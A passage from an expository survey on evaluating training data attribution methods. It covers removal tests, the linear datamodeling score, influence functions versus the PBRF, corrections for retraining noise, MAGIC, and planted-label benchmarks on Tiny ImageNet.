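The *removal test* is closer to what a user might do with attribution scores. The tester deletes the $k$ training examples with the highest scores for a query, retrains, and measures how much the model's output on that query changes. A larger change means the method found examples that mattered more.

Park and colleagues ran this test on CLIP, a type of model that learns to place an image and its caption close together. For each of 100 image–caption pairs, they deleted the 400 training pairs that a method ranked highest, less than 0.5% of the data, and retrained from scratch ten times. Deleting the pairs that TRAK ranked highest lowered the cosine similarity between the image and its caption by 0.36 on average. Deleting the pairs nearest in CLIP's embedding space lowered it by 0.11, and deleting those that TracIn ranked highest had no significant effect.

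Ilyas and colleagues instead looked for the smallest set of training images whose removal makes retrained models misclassify a query, which they call the query's *data support*. Trying every set is impossible, so they removed the 10, 20, 40 and so on training images with the highest datamodel weights for the query, retrained each time, and interpolated to estimate how many removals would cause a misclassification. They increased this estimate by 20% as a safety margin and retrained to check it. For about half of 300 CIFAR-10 test images, removing 250 or fewer of the 50,000 training images was enough. For a fifth of the 300, removing fewer than 40 was enough, whereas the best of the other methods had to remove over 600 to flip the same share.

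The retraining check confirmed more than 90% of these sets. It proves that removing a given set is sufficient, but a smaller set may also be sufficient, so the sizes are upper limits on the minimum.

A removal test and an LDS can rank methods differently because they use different training sets. Suppose a method correctly identifies the 250 most important examples for a query. A random half of the training set will contain about 125 of them, and nearly always between 109 and 141. The LDS therefore uses no training sets that come close to excluding all 250, while the removal test uses only that kind. The removal test also gives no information about the other 49,750 scores. In the example with four numbers, deleting the top-scored number can't distinguish the influence scores from the method that credits only the 6, because both rank the 6 first. If a method swapped the scores of the 3 and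 the 6, the removal test would delete the 3, which changes nothing, but the method would still have an LDS of 0.54.

The removal test also doesn't check the size of the effect a method predicts. Two methods that predict effects of 0.01 and 10 get the same result if they select the same examples for removal. To test the predictions too, Ilyas and colleagues compared predicted and measured changes after removing 10 to 1,280 images. The removal test also needs a comparison with random removals of the same size, because losing any data can hurt a model. When Quirke and colleagues filtered out the 10% of training tokens that MAGIC ranked highest, the loss on their evaluation rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%.

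### Do the effects add up?

Adding scores makes sense only under *additivity*, the assumption that a group's effect is the sum of its members' scores. Some methods are explicitly built on this assumption. For influence functions, it follows from the first-order approximation in the example weights, which is a sum with one term per example.

Additivity fails even for the mean of four numbers. Deleting the 3 alone leaves the output at 3, and deleting the 6 alone lowers it to 2. If the effects were additive, deleting both would also lower it to 2, but it falls to 1.5. The influence scores still had a perfect LDS because all the subsets had the same size. For any pair, the output is exactly 3 plus twice the sum of the scores. Testing subsets of different sizes would reveal the problem. For example, the scores sum to 0.75 both for the subset with only the 6 and for the subset with the 3 and the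 6, but the outputs are 6 and 4.5.

Duplicates cause a failure that shows up even when all the subsets are the same size. As with copies A and B earlier, each of two identical documents can have a LOO effect of zero. A method that reported these effects perfectly would predict that a subset with neither document does as well as one with both. It would get a perfect score on LOO but could do badly on the LDS, because the two tests have different targets.

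The best evidence that additive scores can work for real networks comes from the deletion experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. They chose which images to delete in five ways, including by influence functions, TracIn and similarity of representations, and tried six deletion sizes for each. They had fitted the datamodels only on random halves of CIFAR-10 and random 75% subsets of a satellite photograph dataset, so the nearly complete training sets left after deletion were unlike any used for fitting. Predicted and measured changes still had a rank correlation of 0.98 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 on the satellite photographs.

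This shows that some set of additive scores predicts retraining well on these datasets. It doesn't show that summed LOO effects do, because the regression weights were fit to groups from the start. Ilyas and colleagues say they have "very little justification" for expecting a linear function to capture something as complicated as training, and they leave it as an open problem.

A low LDS may result from the choice of output rather than from the method. Park and colleagues point out that if an output isn't close to a linear function of the training examples, no method that adds up scores can predict it well. Ilyas and colleagues used the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit, because recording only whether the network was right or wrong suits linear regression badly and discards the network's confidence.

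### How much data to keep

The fraction $\alpha$ changes what the LDS rewards. For half-size subsets, Ilyas and colleagues show that an ordinary regression weight is, up to a constant factor, the average output of models trained with an example minus the average for those trained without it. Duplicates show how this difference depends on $\alpha$. Suppose a large training set has $k$ copies of a document, and the model learns a fact if it sees at least one. One particular copy makes a difference only when the subset contains none of the other $k-1$, so its average effect is about

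$$(1-\alpha)^{k-1}.$$

If a document appears twice and $\alpha=0.5$, each copy has half the effect of a unique document. If it appears ten times, each copy has only 0.002 times the effect, so the LDS would barely penalise a method that missed all ten. With $\alpha=0.1$, each of the ten copies has 0.39 times the effect, and missing them would lower the LDS substantially.

But small subsets can make attribution worse for queries that depend on only a few unusual training images. Most of the other relevant images are missing from small subsets as well, and Ilyas and colleagues argue that the regression then spreads the credit over a large group and may fail to pick out the few images that matter. They expect the best value of $\alpha$ to be smaller for predictions that depend on larger groups of examples. A simulation with overlapping groups supported this, but they have no general theory of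 it.

Smaller subsets also produce models less like the user's. A network trained on half the data is usually less accurate than the original, and may get the query right or wrong for different reasons. To check whether the fraction affected their results, Park and colleagues scored TRAK on both 50% and 75% subsets for two classes of CIFAR. The scores of individual queries were highly correlated between the two, which suggests that the choice of fraction matters little in this range. TRAK's success in the removal test suggests that its scores are also useful when nearly all the data remains. The check is weaker evidence about methods that rely on small changes to the original model, because deleting half of the training set is a very large change.

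### Influence functions and the proximal Bregman response function

The derivation of influence functions starts from the removal of one example, so a LOO correlation near zero looks like a plain failure. Basu and colleagues concluded in 2020 that influence estimates in deep networks are often "fragile". In 2022 a group including Roger Grosse disputed this: Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argue that the estimates are fairly accurate, but for a different quantity from the LOO effect. They split the disagreement between influence functions and LOO retraining into five parts:

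- The *warm-start gap* arises because LOO retraining usually starts from random weights, while an influence function describes the surroundings of the trained ones. A large network has many solutions that fit the data equally well, and different starting points lead to different solutions.
- The *proximity gap* comes from the damping term that keeps the Hessian invertible. It acts as a penalty on moving away from the trained weights, and ordinary retraining has no such penalty.
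- The *non-convergence gap* appears when training stopped before the loss reached its minimum. Part of the change after retraining then comes from extra training, which would have happened without any deletion.
- The *linearisation error* is the cost of extrapolating along a straight line from a very small change in weight to a full deletion.
- The *solver error* comes from approximating the product of the inverse Hessian and the gradient.

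Bae and colleagues use the word "error" only for linearisation and the solver, because the gaps are differences between two quantities rather than mistakes in calculating one.

A LOO test can mislead if training has not converged. In the example of the four numbers, suppose training stops early, when the output has risen from 0 to only 2. The tester deletes the 6 and continues training until the output settles. It stays at 2, the mean of the remaining numbers, so the deletion appears to have no effect. But continuing to train on all four numbers would have raised the output to 3. Deleting the 6 therefore lowered the final output by 1, which cancelled out the increase from the extra training.

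To remove the effect of extra training, Bae and colleagues define the *proximal Bregman response function* (PBRF). For the deletion of example $z_j$ from a model with trained parameters $\hat\theta$, it is the solution of

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i(\theta,\hat\theta)\;-\;\frac1n L(z_j,\theta)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2.$$

The sum penalises changes to the model's predictions on the training data. Each $D_i$ is a *Bregman divergence*, which is the change in the loss on example $i$ when the model's output moves, minus the change predicted by a linear approximation at the old output. It is zero when the output stays the same, so the existing model counts as fully trained even if it isn't. For the usual losses, minimising the sum is equivalent to training on the model's own predictions instead of the true labels. The middle term pushes the model to fit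 $z_j$ worse, and the last term, with damping strength $\lambda$, keeps the parameters close to where they were.

In the example where training stopped at 2, with no damping, the PBRF moves the output from 2 to 0.67, a change of −1.33. The influence estimate, $(2-6)/4=-1$, has the right sign and three quarters of the right size, as it did for the fully trained model, whereas the LOO test gave zero.

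Bae and colleagues trained logistic regression, several image networks, an autoencoder and a small language model, then retrained each one 20 times, deleting a different random example each time. The three gaps accounted for most of the disagreement in every model except logistic regression, where all five parts were small. In the language model, non-convergence was the largest gap. Bae and colleagues also compared influence estimates of the change in test loss with three kinds of ground truth, using networks trained on a tenth of MNIST. Each cell gives the Pearson correlation, then the Spearman correlation.

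| Ground truth | Multilayer perceptron | LeNet | AlexNet | VGG13 | ResNet-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from the original starting weights | −0.55 / 0.01 | −0.19 / 0.12 | −0.16 / −0.08 | 0.45 / −0.07 | 0.09 / −0.06 |
| Retraining from the trained weights | 0.22 / 0.35 | 0.32 / 0.25 | 0.51 / 0.58 | −0.28 / −0.51 | 0.02 / 0.09 |
| PBRF | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.93 / 0.52 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.98 / 0.77 | 0.81 / 0.76 |

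With 20 deletions, a correlation between unrelated numbers has a standard error of about 0.23, so most of the figures for retraining from the original starting weights are consistent with no relationship. The PBRF figures are all far above what chance would typically produce, except LeNet's Spearman correlation of 0.52. LeNet's Pearson correlation is much higher, at 0.93, which suggests that a few large effects account for much of the agreement.

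Later work has largely accepted this account. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) treats the PBRF as what influence functions approximate in language models, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, presents it as a response to the poor performance of the original formulation. Influence functions for neural networks usually add damping and replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, a version of the Hessian without negative curvature. *Steering by Influence* (2026) restates that the result is exactly the first-order influence for the PBRF, not just an approximation to the classical formula.

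That exactness is also the PBRF's weakness as a benchmark. Bae and colleagues built it from the approximations that influence functions make, so a close match between the two shows that the linearisation and solver errors are small, but not that the PBRF measures what a user wants to know. They argue that common uses, such as finding mislabelled examples, don't depend on exact retraining effects, and that the PBRF works for those too. Even so, using it to compare influence functions with TracIn or TRAK would favour influence functions by construction.

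The result also depends on $\lambda$, which the tester chooses. As $\lambda$ grows, the inverse of the damped matrix approaches the identity divided by $\lambda$, and the ranking approaches that of Grad-Dot, the plain inner product of gradients. With enough damping, Grad-Dot would therefore look nearly perfect.

A developer can't tell from a low LOO correlation on a neural network whether an influence-function implementation has a bug. Comparing its estimates with the PBRF can reveal this, and the PBRF is also suitable for comparing two ways of approximating the inverse Hessian. But a user who intends to delete data and retrain from scratch will encounter all the gaps that the PBRF leaves out. Bae and colleagues found that as more examples are removed, the linearisation error rises sharply and the warm-start gap also grows. Influence functions can therefore match the PBRF for single deletions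 and still do poorly on an LDS with half of the data removed. For a user who plans to retrain, the low LDS is the relevant result, even if every influence estimate accurately approximates the PBRF.

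## Random variation in retraining and how to correct for it

A retraining test compares a model's outputs before and after a change to the training data. The retraining seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples, also affects these outputs, so part of the measured difference is random.

When a change to the training set is small, random variation between runs can be larger than the effect of the change. Suppose the loss on a query varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, and deleting a certain training example raises the loss by 0.01 on average. The difference between one run with the example and one run without it has a standard deviation of 0.14. Averaging $n$ runs of each kind reduces this to $0.14/\sqrt{n}$, so it takes about 800 runs of each kind to reduce the standard error to half the effect. Deleting half of the training set usually changes the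 output far more, so the linear datamodeling score (LDS) needs many fewer runs than a leave-one-out (LOO) test.

### When the seed matters more than the example

Influence estimates can match LOO effects poorly even when retraining adds little noise. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested influence estimates on networks of increasing size, starting with networks trained on Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements. They used all the examples at every training step and measured each LOO effect by continuing from the trained weights, so the results had almost no random variation. The rank correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.97 for a small network trained with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and 0.51 for the same network without it. Widening a network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

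Basu and colleagues found that the effects measured by retraining on ImageNet were noisy, so a low correlation there is only weak evidence against influence functions. The low correlations on Iris are stronger evidence. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) later re-examined these experiments and the procedures for validating influence estimates.

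Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured the noise directly. They used datasets small enough that they could remove each training example in turn and retrain. One had 150 MNIST training digits and 900 test images, which gave 135,000 pairs of a training example and a query. The other had 500 CIFAR-10 training images and 500 test images, which gave 250,000 pairs. They trained ten networks on the full training set and ten on each set with one example missing, and kept the last five checkpoints of each network. They then ran a t-test on each pair to check whether the average leave-one-out (LOO) effect differed from zero.

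They did this once with new starting weights for each of the ten networks, and once with the same starting weights but a new random grouping of the examples into batches. The table gives the average p-values for a two-layer network, where a high value means that noise hides the effect.

| Dataset and source of randomness | Measured LOO effect | Influence functions | Grad-Dot | Grad-Cos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
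| MNIST, starting weights | 0.331 | 0.352 | 0.363 | 0.003 |
| MNIST, batches | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| CIFAR-10, starting weights | 0.692 | 0.575 | 0.587 | 0.356 |
| CIFAR-10, batches | 0.487 | 0.484 | 0.517 | 0.236 |

The p-values work better as a relative scale than as literal probabilities. The test treats all 2,500 pairs of a model trained with the example and a model trained without it as independent measurements, which they aren't. In a correct test, p-values would average 0.5 when there is no effect, and one of the averages for CIFAR-10 is well above that.

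The relative differences are still informative. Varying the starting weights adds more noise than varying the batches, and larger models are noisier. When only the batches varied on MNIST, the average p-value for the LOO effect was 0.025 for a two-layer network, 0.370 for a three-layer network and 0.786 for a vision transformer, even though the transformer was fine-tuned through a small add-on with about as many trainable parameters as the three-layer network.

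Grad-Cos scores were much steadier than the LOO effects they were supposed to estimate, which Nguyen and colleagues call overconfidence. A user who judged methods only by how consistent their scores were across several models would wrongly conclude that Grad-Cos was the most reliable of the three.

None of the methods' average scores correlated with the average LOO effects on MNIST. The gradient methods agreed much better with the effect of one additional training step on the example, which is a small change to a finished model. However, these correlations come from the runs with varying starting weights, and ten independent starts may be too few to measure such small effects. The lack of correlation with LOO effects therefore doesn't show that the methods would fail against a precise reference.

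Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing methods only on pairs with little noise, and they found such pairs in most of their experiments. This makes the reference more trustworthy, but finding the pairs requires the same mass retraining that makes LOO tests compute-intensive. It also restricts the benchmark to examples with unusually consistent effects, and a method may score differently on the rest.

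### How noise lowers the LDS

The LDS also has a noisy reference, but here the size of the problem can be calculated. Vary and colleagues trace the error in an LDS to the retraining seeds, randomness in the attribution method, and the limited number of subsets.

To see the effect of the seeds, write $F(S)$ for the output on a query averaged over all possible training runs on the subset $S$. This is the quantity that a tester wants to compare with the summed attribution scores. A single run gives $F(S)$ plus some noise. If the tester averages $R$ runs per subset, the variance of the outputs across subsets is

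$$\sigma_F^2 + \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{R},$$

where $\sigma_F^2$ is the variance that comes from the subsets and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the variance between runs on the same subset. The noise averages to zero and is independent of the attribution scores, so it leaves their covariance with the outputs unchanged. A Pearson correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, and only one of these has grown. With $\lambda = \sigma_\varepsilon^2/\sigma_F^2$ as the noise-to-signal ratio,

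$$\text{observed correlation} = \frac{\text{true correlation}}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}.$$

Statisticians call this *attenuation*. Using more subsets makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the attenuation, because every subset has the same amount of noise.

Vary and colleagues measured $\lambda$ on three tasks, using subsets that each contained half of the training data. They trained 12,000 models for CIFAR-10 (300 subsets with 40 seeds each) and 8,000 for each of the two language tasks. The last three columns of the table, calculated from the formula, show the Pearson correlation that a perfect attribution method would reach on a query with the median ratio.

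| Task and model | Median $\lambda$ | 1 seed | 5 seeds | 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 trained from scratch | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| QNLI, fine-tuned BERT | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.995 |
| WikiText-2, fine-tuned GPT-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

Raw scores from different tasks therefore can't be compared directly, even if everyone uses the usual five seeds. By the same arithmetic, an observed correlation of 0.40 corresponds to a true correlation of 0.52 on CIFAR-10 but 0.41 on QNLI. A tester would need about 90 seeds per subset on CIFAR-10 to match the ceiling that five seeds give on QNLI.

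The starting weights may explain much of the difference between the tasks, though the tasks also differ in many other ways. Each CIFAR-10 run starts from new random weights, whereas the GPT-2 runs all start from the same pretrained model, and their seeds control only the data order and dropout (randomly switching off units during training). This explanation would fit the finding that starting weights are the larger source of noise in LOO effects.

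Attenuation matters less when methods are compared on the same retrained models. For any one query, it shrinks every method's correlation by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change. Averaging over queries could still change the ranking slightly if one method does best on noisy queries and another on less noisy ones.

### Subtracting the noise

The obvious remedy is to train more models per subset, but with a fixed budget this leaves fewer subsets. Vary and colleagues instead estimate the noise and subtract it:

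1. Train at least two models with different seeds on each subset.
2. Calculate the variance between the models within each subset, and average these variances over the subsets to estimate $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$.
3. Calculate the variance of the subset averages, and subtract $\sigma_\varepsilon^2/R$ from it to estimate $\sigma_F^2$.
4. Recalculate the correlation with this smaller variance.

Suppose $\sigma_F^2$ is 1 and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is 3.43, as for a typical CIFAR-10 query, and a method has a true correlation of 0.50. With two seeds per subset, the subset averages have a variance of $1+3.43/2 = 2.715$, and the observed correlation is $0.50/\sqrt{2.715}\approx 0.30$. Subtracting the noise term, $3.43/2 = 1.715$, from the variance brings the correlation back to 0.50.

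If $N$ retrainings are divided between seeds and subsets in the best way, the error of plain averaging shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/3}$. The corrected estimate's error shrinks faster, in proportion to $N^{-1/2}$. Making the error ten times smaller therefore takes 1,000 times as many retrainings with plain averaging, but only 100 times as many with the correction. On CIFAR-10, the correction with two seeds removed much of the error that remained after plain averaging with 20 seeds.

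The calculation uses Pearson correlations, but the LDS is a Spearman correlation. Vary and colleagues convert one into the other with

$$\rho_{\text{Spearman}} = \frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin\!\left(\frac{\rho_{\text{Pearson}}}{2}\right),$$

which is exact if the summed scores and the outputs follow a joint normal distribution. This lowers the five-seed ceiling for CIFAR-10 from 0.77 to about 0.75. The conversion was accurate to within 0.006 on average in each of 220 test settings, although the WikiText-2 outputs were clearly not normally distributed. The LDS of about 0.36 that TRAK reached on CIFAR-10 with 100 models would be roughly 0.47 without retraining noise, if the median ratio applies to every query.

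Published scores include the attenuation, so a tester may want to reproduce a five-seed score instead of a noise-free one. To do this, the tester uses the same estimates to correct a two-seed result, then divides it by $\sqrt{1+\lambda/5}$. This matched the accuracy of actual five-seed averaging with 2 to 5 times fewer retrainings. A test with 500 retrained models would then need 100 to 250.

The correction is less reliable when there are few models or a lot of noise. The estimate of $\sigma_F^2$ can be negative, in which case the basic procedure returns a correlation of zero. In their experiments, Vary and colleagues didn't let the corrected variance fall below a quarter of the observed variance. This prevents absurd results but leaves some attenuation for queries where $\lambda/R$ is above 3.

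### Too few subsets

A Spearman correlation from a small sample is also biased, even without any retraining noise. The size of the bias depends on *Kendall's tau*, which compares the subsets two at a time. It is the share of pairs that the method puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. With $M$ subsets, a true Spearman correlation $\rho$ and a true tau of $\tau$, the average error is

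$$\frac{3(\tau-\rho)}{M+1}.$$

Tau is usually closer to zero than $\rho$ is, so small samples make methods look worse than they are. For normally distributed data with a Pearson correlation of 0.50, $\rho$ is 0.48 and $\tau$ is 0.33. The formula then gives an average error of −0.09 with 4 subsets, −0.014 with 32 and −0.004 with 100. Averaging over thousands of queries doesn't remove this error, because it has the same sign for nearly all of them.

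The bias can be removed with an estimator that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1948, which combines the two sample correlations:

$$\hat\rho_{\text{unbiased}} = \frac{(M+1)\,\hat\rho - 3\,\hat\tau}{M-2}.$$

If a method orders four subsets correctly except for swapping two neighbours, the Spearman correlation is 0.80. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so tau is 0.67. The corrected value is $(5\times0.80-3\times0.67)/2 = 1$, a perfect score even though the ranking has an error. The estimator is right on average but can be far off for a single query.

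Vary and colleagues tested the corrected calculation using TRAK, averaging over 2,000 CIFAR-10 queries. With 32 subsets, it was as accurate as the ordinary calculation with 96, and with 4 subsets its error was only 3.2%. They measured these errors against the LDS on all 300 of their subsets, and each subset's output was an average over 40 seeds. Someone with 4 subsets and two seeds each should expect a much larger error.

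### Randomness in the attribution method

Attribution scores also vary, because they depend on which trained model the method is applied to and sometimes on random projections. The same formula gives how much this lowers the LDS, with the number of averaged attribution runs $E$ in place of $R$ and the method's noise-to-signal ratio $c$ in place of $\lambda$.

Removing this noise from a score would be misleading, however. Retraining noise is a defect of the reference, whereas a user who runs an unstable method once gets the unstable scores. Vary and colleagues therefore use the formula to forecast how a larger ensemble would score. Going from $K$ attribution runs to $E$ multiplies the Pearson correlation by

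$$\sqrt{\frac{1+c/K}{1+c/E}}.$$

If $c$ is 2, for example, a correlation of 0.30 with two runs would rise to about 0.39 with ten. The forecasts from two runs were within 0.008 of the measured scores, except for TRAK with one model per run on CIFAR-10, which varied so much that the forecast needed five runs.

### Attributing one fixed run

A benchmark can use a different target instead of correcting the reference. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) calls separating the target from the method of approximating it a major lesson of recent attribution work. The LDS compares scores with an average over many training runs, and that average may not describe the one model whose mistake a user wants to explain.

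To remove retraining noise, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) define *single-model attribution* in *MAGIC*. They fix the model's starting weights and the order of the data, and delete an example by setting its weight in the loss to zero, so the other examples keep their places in the batches. The output then depends only on the data weights, so a perfect method could in principle score 1.

MAGIC calculates how the final output would respond to a tiny change in the weight of each training example. It works backwards from the output through every training step, adding up each example's contributions. This gives the exact influence function for that training run, without assuming that training reached a minimum. Its prediction for a larger deletion is still a straight-line extrapolation.

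When random 1% subsets of CIFAR-10 were dropped, MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.96, against about 0.25 for existing methods. For the language model Gemma-2B, it reached 0.97, while the other methods did no better than chance. The scores fell as the share of deleted data grew towards 20%, because the extrapolation became less accurate. Quirke and colleagues repeated another of these experiments, on GPT-2, with their own code and 400 retrained models. MAGIC scored 0.98, and the next best method, SOURCE, scored 0.39.

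Such small deletions would be hard to test without fixing the seed. If effects are additive, the variance across subsets is proportional to $p(1-p)$ when a share $p$ of the data is missing, so it is 25 times smaller for $p=0.01$ than for $p=0.5$. If the noise stays the same, $\lambda$ for CIFAR-10 would rise from 3.43 to about 87, and a perfect method would reach a Pearson correlation of only 0.23 with five seeds.

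The fixed run also puts some of MAGIC's competitors at a disadvantage. TRAK predicts an average over runs, so it could predict that average perfectly and still miss how one particular run responds. The comparison doesn't show how much of TRAK's error comes from this mismatch and how much from mistakes in its calculations. Whether the target is one run or an average may also help explain why EK-FAC scores 0.26 in the GPT-2 experiment by Quirke and colleagues but 0.46 in the one by Vary and colleagues, which averages over five retraining seeds and ten attribution models.

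Ilyas and Engstrom argue that predicting the behavior of a single model is harder than predicting the average over seeds, because perfect single-model predictions could be averaged to give the second, but perfect predictions of the average wouldn't give the result for each seed. But a result for one seed may not hold for another, so a user who plans to delete data and retrain with new random choices needs the average effect.

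MAGIC also needs the complete training procedure and a separate backward pass for each query. Each query takes 3 to 5 times as much compute as training the model. For one CIFAR-10 query, MAGIC was 20 to 100 times faster than TRAK or EK-FAC, but their running times hardly depend on the number of queries, so the advantage would disappear somewhere between 20 and 100 queries. For the 2,000 queries of a typical LDS test, MAGIC would take as much compute as 6,000 to 10,000 training runs, far more than the 500 needed for the retrained models.

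Finally, training has to be *smooth*, which means roughly that doubling a small change in an example's weight should double the change in the output. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom often solve this by training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point, but the scores then leave out whatever the model learned in those steps.

### Attributing the distribution of outcomes

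In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) instead include the randomness in what attribution methods should predict. They treat a trained model as a random draw from all the models that training on the data could produce. An example's influence is then the difference between the distributions of outputs with and without the example in the training data.

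A benchmark can compare the means of the two distributions, as the LDS already does, or their variances. It can also use the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far the outputs in one distribution would have to move to turn it into the other. Suppose a query's margin is 2 in every run that includes a certain example, but without the example it is 0 in half the runs and 4 in the other half, depending on the randomness in training. The mean is 2 either way, so a test of means would find no influence. But removing the example raises the variance from 0 to 4, and the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is 2.

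Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a similar case in a small regression problem. Removing the example with the greatest Wasserstein influence shifted the mean only modestly but made the outputs much less certain, while a different example had the greatest effect on the mean. On MNIST, they used influence functions to choose examples whose removal was predicted to reduce the variance, and the variance did fall when they retrained without them. This could help make training more repeatable.

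The approach also gives influence functions a new justification that, unlike the original derivation, doesn't require a convex loss. Under certain conditions, including that training settles into a local minimum, adding the influence-function shift to a trained model's parameters gives approximately a random draw from the distribution of models trained without the example. A method can predict this distribution well without matching any one retrained model, so Mlodozeniec and colleagues see low LOO correlations as the expected result of a noisy reference, not as evidence that LOO is broken.

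A reference based on changes in the output distribution takes even more retraining. If the outputs are normally distributed, the standard error of a variance estimated from $n$ runs is $\sqrt{2/(n-1)}$ times the true variance. That is 71% with five runs, and reducing it to 10% takes about 200. The published demonstrations use small models. A change in the distribution also can't explain why a particular model gave a particular answer.

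### Errors that come from the method

If a benchmark removes retraining noise, a method's low score must have another cause. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) examine methods that follow a training run step by step. They compute the ground truth by leaving one example out of a single training step, replaying the rest of the run unchanged and measuring the change in loss. Graphics processors round numbers slightly differently from run to run, so the replay isn't perfectly repeatable, but this error was small.

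The larger errors came from the methods. Existing formulas assume plain gradient descent, but most modern models are trained with AdamW, which also keeps running averages of past gradients and scales each parameter's step separately. The study introduces a version of the formula that follows AdamW's updates. The table compares how the new and older formulas rank-correlate with the ground truth.

| Model and data | Learning rate | Formula for gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
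|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Using the correct optimizer in the formula helped in every case, but correlations were still low when the learning rate was high. The formula replaces each update with a linear approximation, which is less accurate for larger steps, and the errors accumulate until the end of training. Examples from early steps are therefore harder to attribute than examples from late ones. Averaging over more seeds would not fix these errors. A benchmark that uses a very low learning rate can make such methods look more accurate than they would be on a normal training run.

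Deng and colleagues also derive a formula that estimates, without retraining, the error in the predicted parameter change for each example. Its estimates had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true errors. But all these results are for removing an example from a single training step. Most training runs use each example several times, so deleting it from the dataset would remove it from every step that used it.

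## Controlled datasets with known causes

Retraining tests require training many models because nobody knows in advance which training examples caused an output. A benchmark designer can avoid most of that work by choosing the cause beforehand, which is called *planted ground truth*. The designer alters some training examples in a way that should produce a recognisable behaviour and trains one model on the altered data. A good attribution method should rank the altered examples first for queries that show the behaviour. Designers also plant invented facts in text, but most of the established tests use images.

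Planting shows that a group of examples caused an effect, but not how much each example contributed. It also depends on the assumption that the model learned what the designer planted. Bareeva and colleagues are cautious about this in quanda and class only the linear datamodeling score as ground truth. They list tests with false labels, merged classes and shortcuts as practical tasks, and the mixed-datasets test as a heuristic.

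### Four tests on Tiny ImageNet

To demonstrate quanda, Bareeva and colleagues made two altered copies of Tiny ImageNet, a reduced, 200-class version of the ImageNet photograph collection. The first copy contains the first three changes in the table, and the second contains only the false labels.

| Test | What they planted | Queries | Score | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subclass detection | One label for all kinds of cat and one for all kinds of dog | Test images of the merged classes | Share of queries whose top-ranked training example has the same original class | The network still treats the kinds differently |
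| Shortcut detection | A yellow box on 20% of the pomegranate images | Images with the box that the network calls pomegranates | Area under the precision–recall curve for boxed training images | The network relies on the box |
| Mixed datasets | 200 sketches of pandas, all labelled "basketball" | New panda sketches that the network calls basketballs | Area under the precision–recall curve for the training sketches | The sketches differ clearly from the photographs |
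| False labels | Wrong labels on 30% of the images | Each training image is its own query | Area under the detection curve | The network can learn a false label only from the image that has it |

They took a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, pretrained on ImageNet, and fine-tuned one copy on each dataset for ten epochs. The network for the first three tests reached 56% accuracy, and the one trained with false labels reached 43%. Guessing would give about 0.5%, so both networks learned a lot, but these figures don't show whether the planting worked, because a network could reach 56% without ever using the yellow box.

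The earlier training also complicates the tests. Tiny ImageNet's photographs come from ImageNet, so the network had probably been trained on many of them with their correct labels, including separate labels for dog breeds. It probably does distinguish the breeds, as the subclass test assumes, but it may have learned this from the earlier data, which the methods can't score.

### False labels

The false-label test ranks training examples by self-influence, assuming that nothing else in the data supports a false label. *Integrated Influence* (2025) explains that this requires the link between image and label in each mislabelled example to differ from the link in correctly labelled examples and in other mislabelled ones. Random flips satisfy both conditions, but real labelling errors often don't. If annotators label every husky as a wolf, the mislabelled examples support one another, as duplicates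 do. A method that does well on random flips may therefore miss systematic errors like this, which matter more.

The ranking can also produce false alarms. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that self-influence is high for any example that is "one of its kind". The only photograph of a hairless cat in a training set would therefore have high self-influence even if it were correctly labeled.

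Two different scores for this test go by the name of "area under the curve". quanda uses the detection curve, which shows the share of false labels found so far. In dattri, Deng and colleagues use the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen false label ranks above a randomly chosen correct one. If a fraction $r$ of the labels are false, the two are related by

$$\text{detection area} = \tfrac{r}{2} + (1-r)\times\text{ROC area}.$$

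When 30% of the labels are false, an ROC area of 0.90 is equivalent to a detection area of 0.78. A random ranking gets 0.5 on both.

Deng and colleagues found that most methods scored above 0.5 on MNIST and some came close to 1. On CIFAR-10 with a nine-layer ResNet, only TRAK did meaningfully better than chance. This is surprising given TracIn's earlier success on CIFAR-10, but Deng and colleagues used a different network and only 5,000 training images.

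Results also vary between networks trained on the same data. Nguyen and colleagues trained 50 networks on small datasets with 10% false labels, and the share of those labels that ranked near the top differed widely between networks. Their MNIST set had 150 digits and so only 15 false labels, which meant that finding one more raised the share by almost 7 percentage points.

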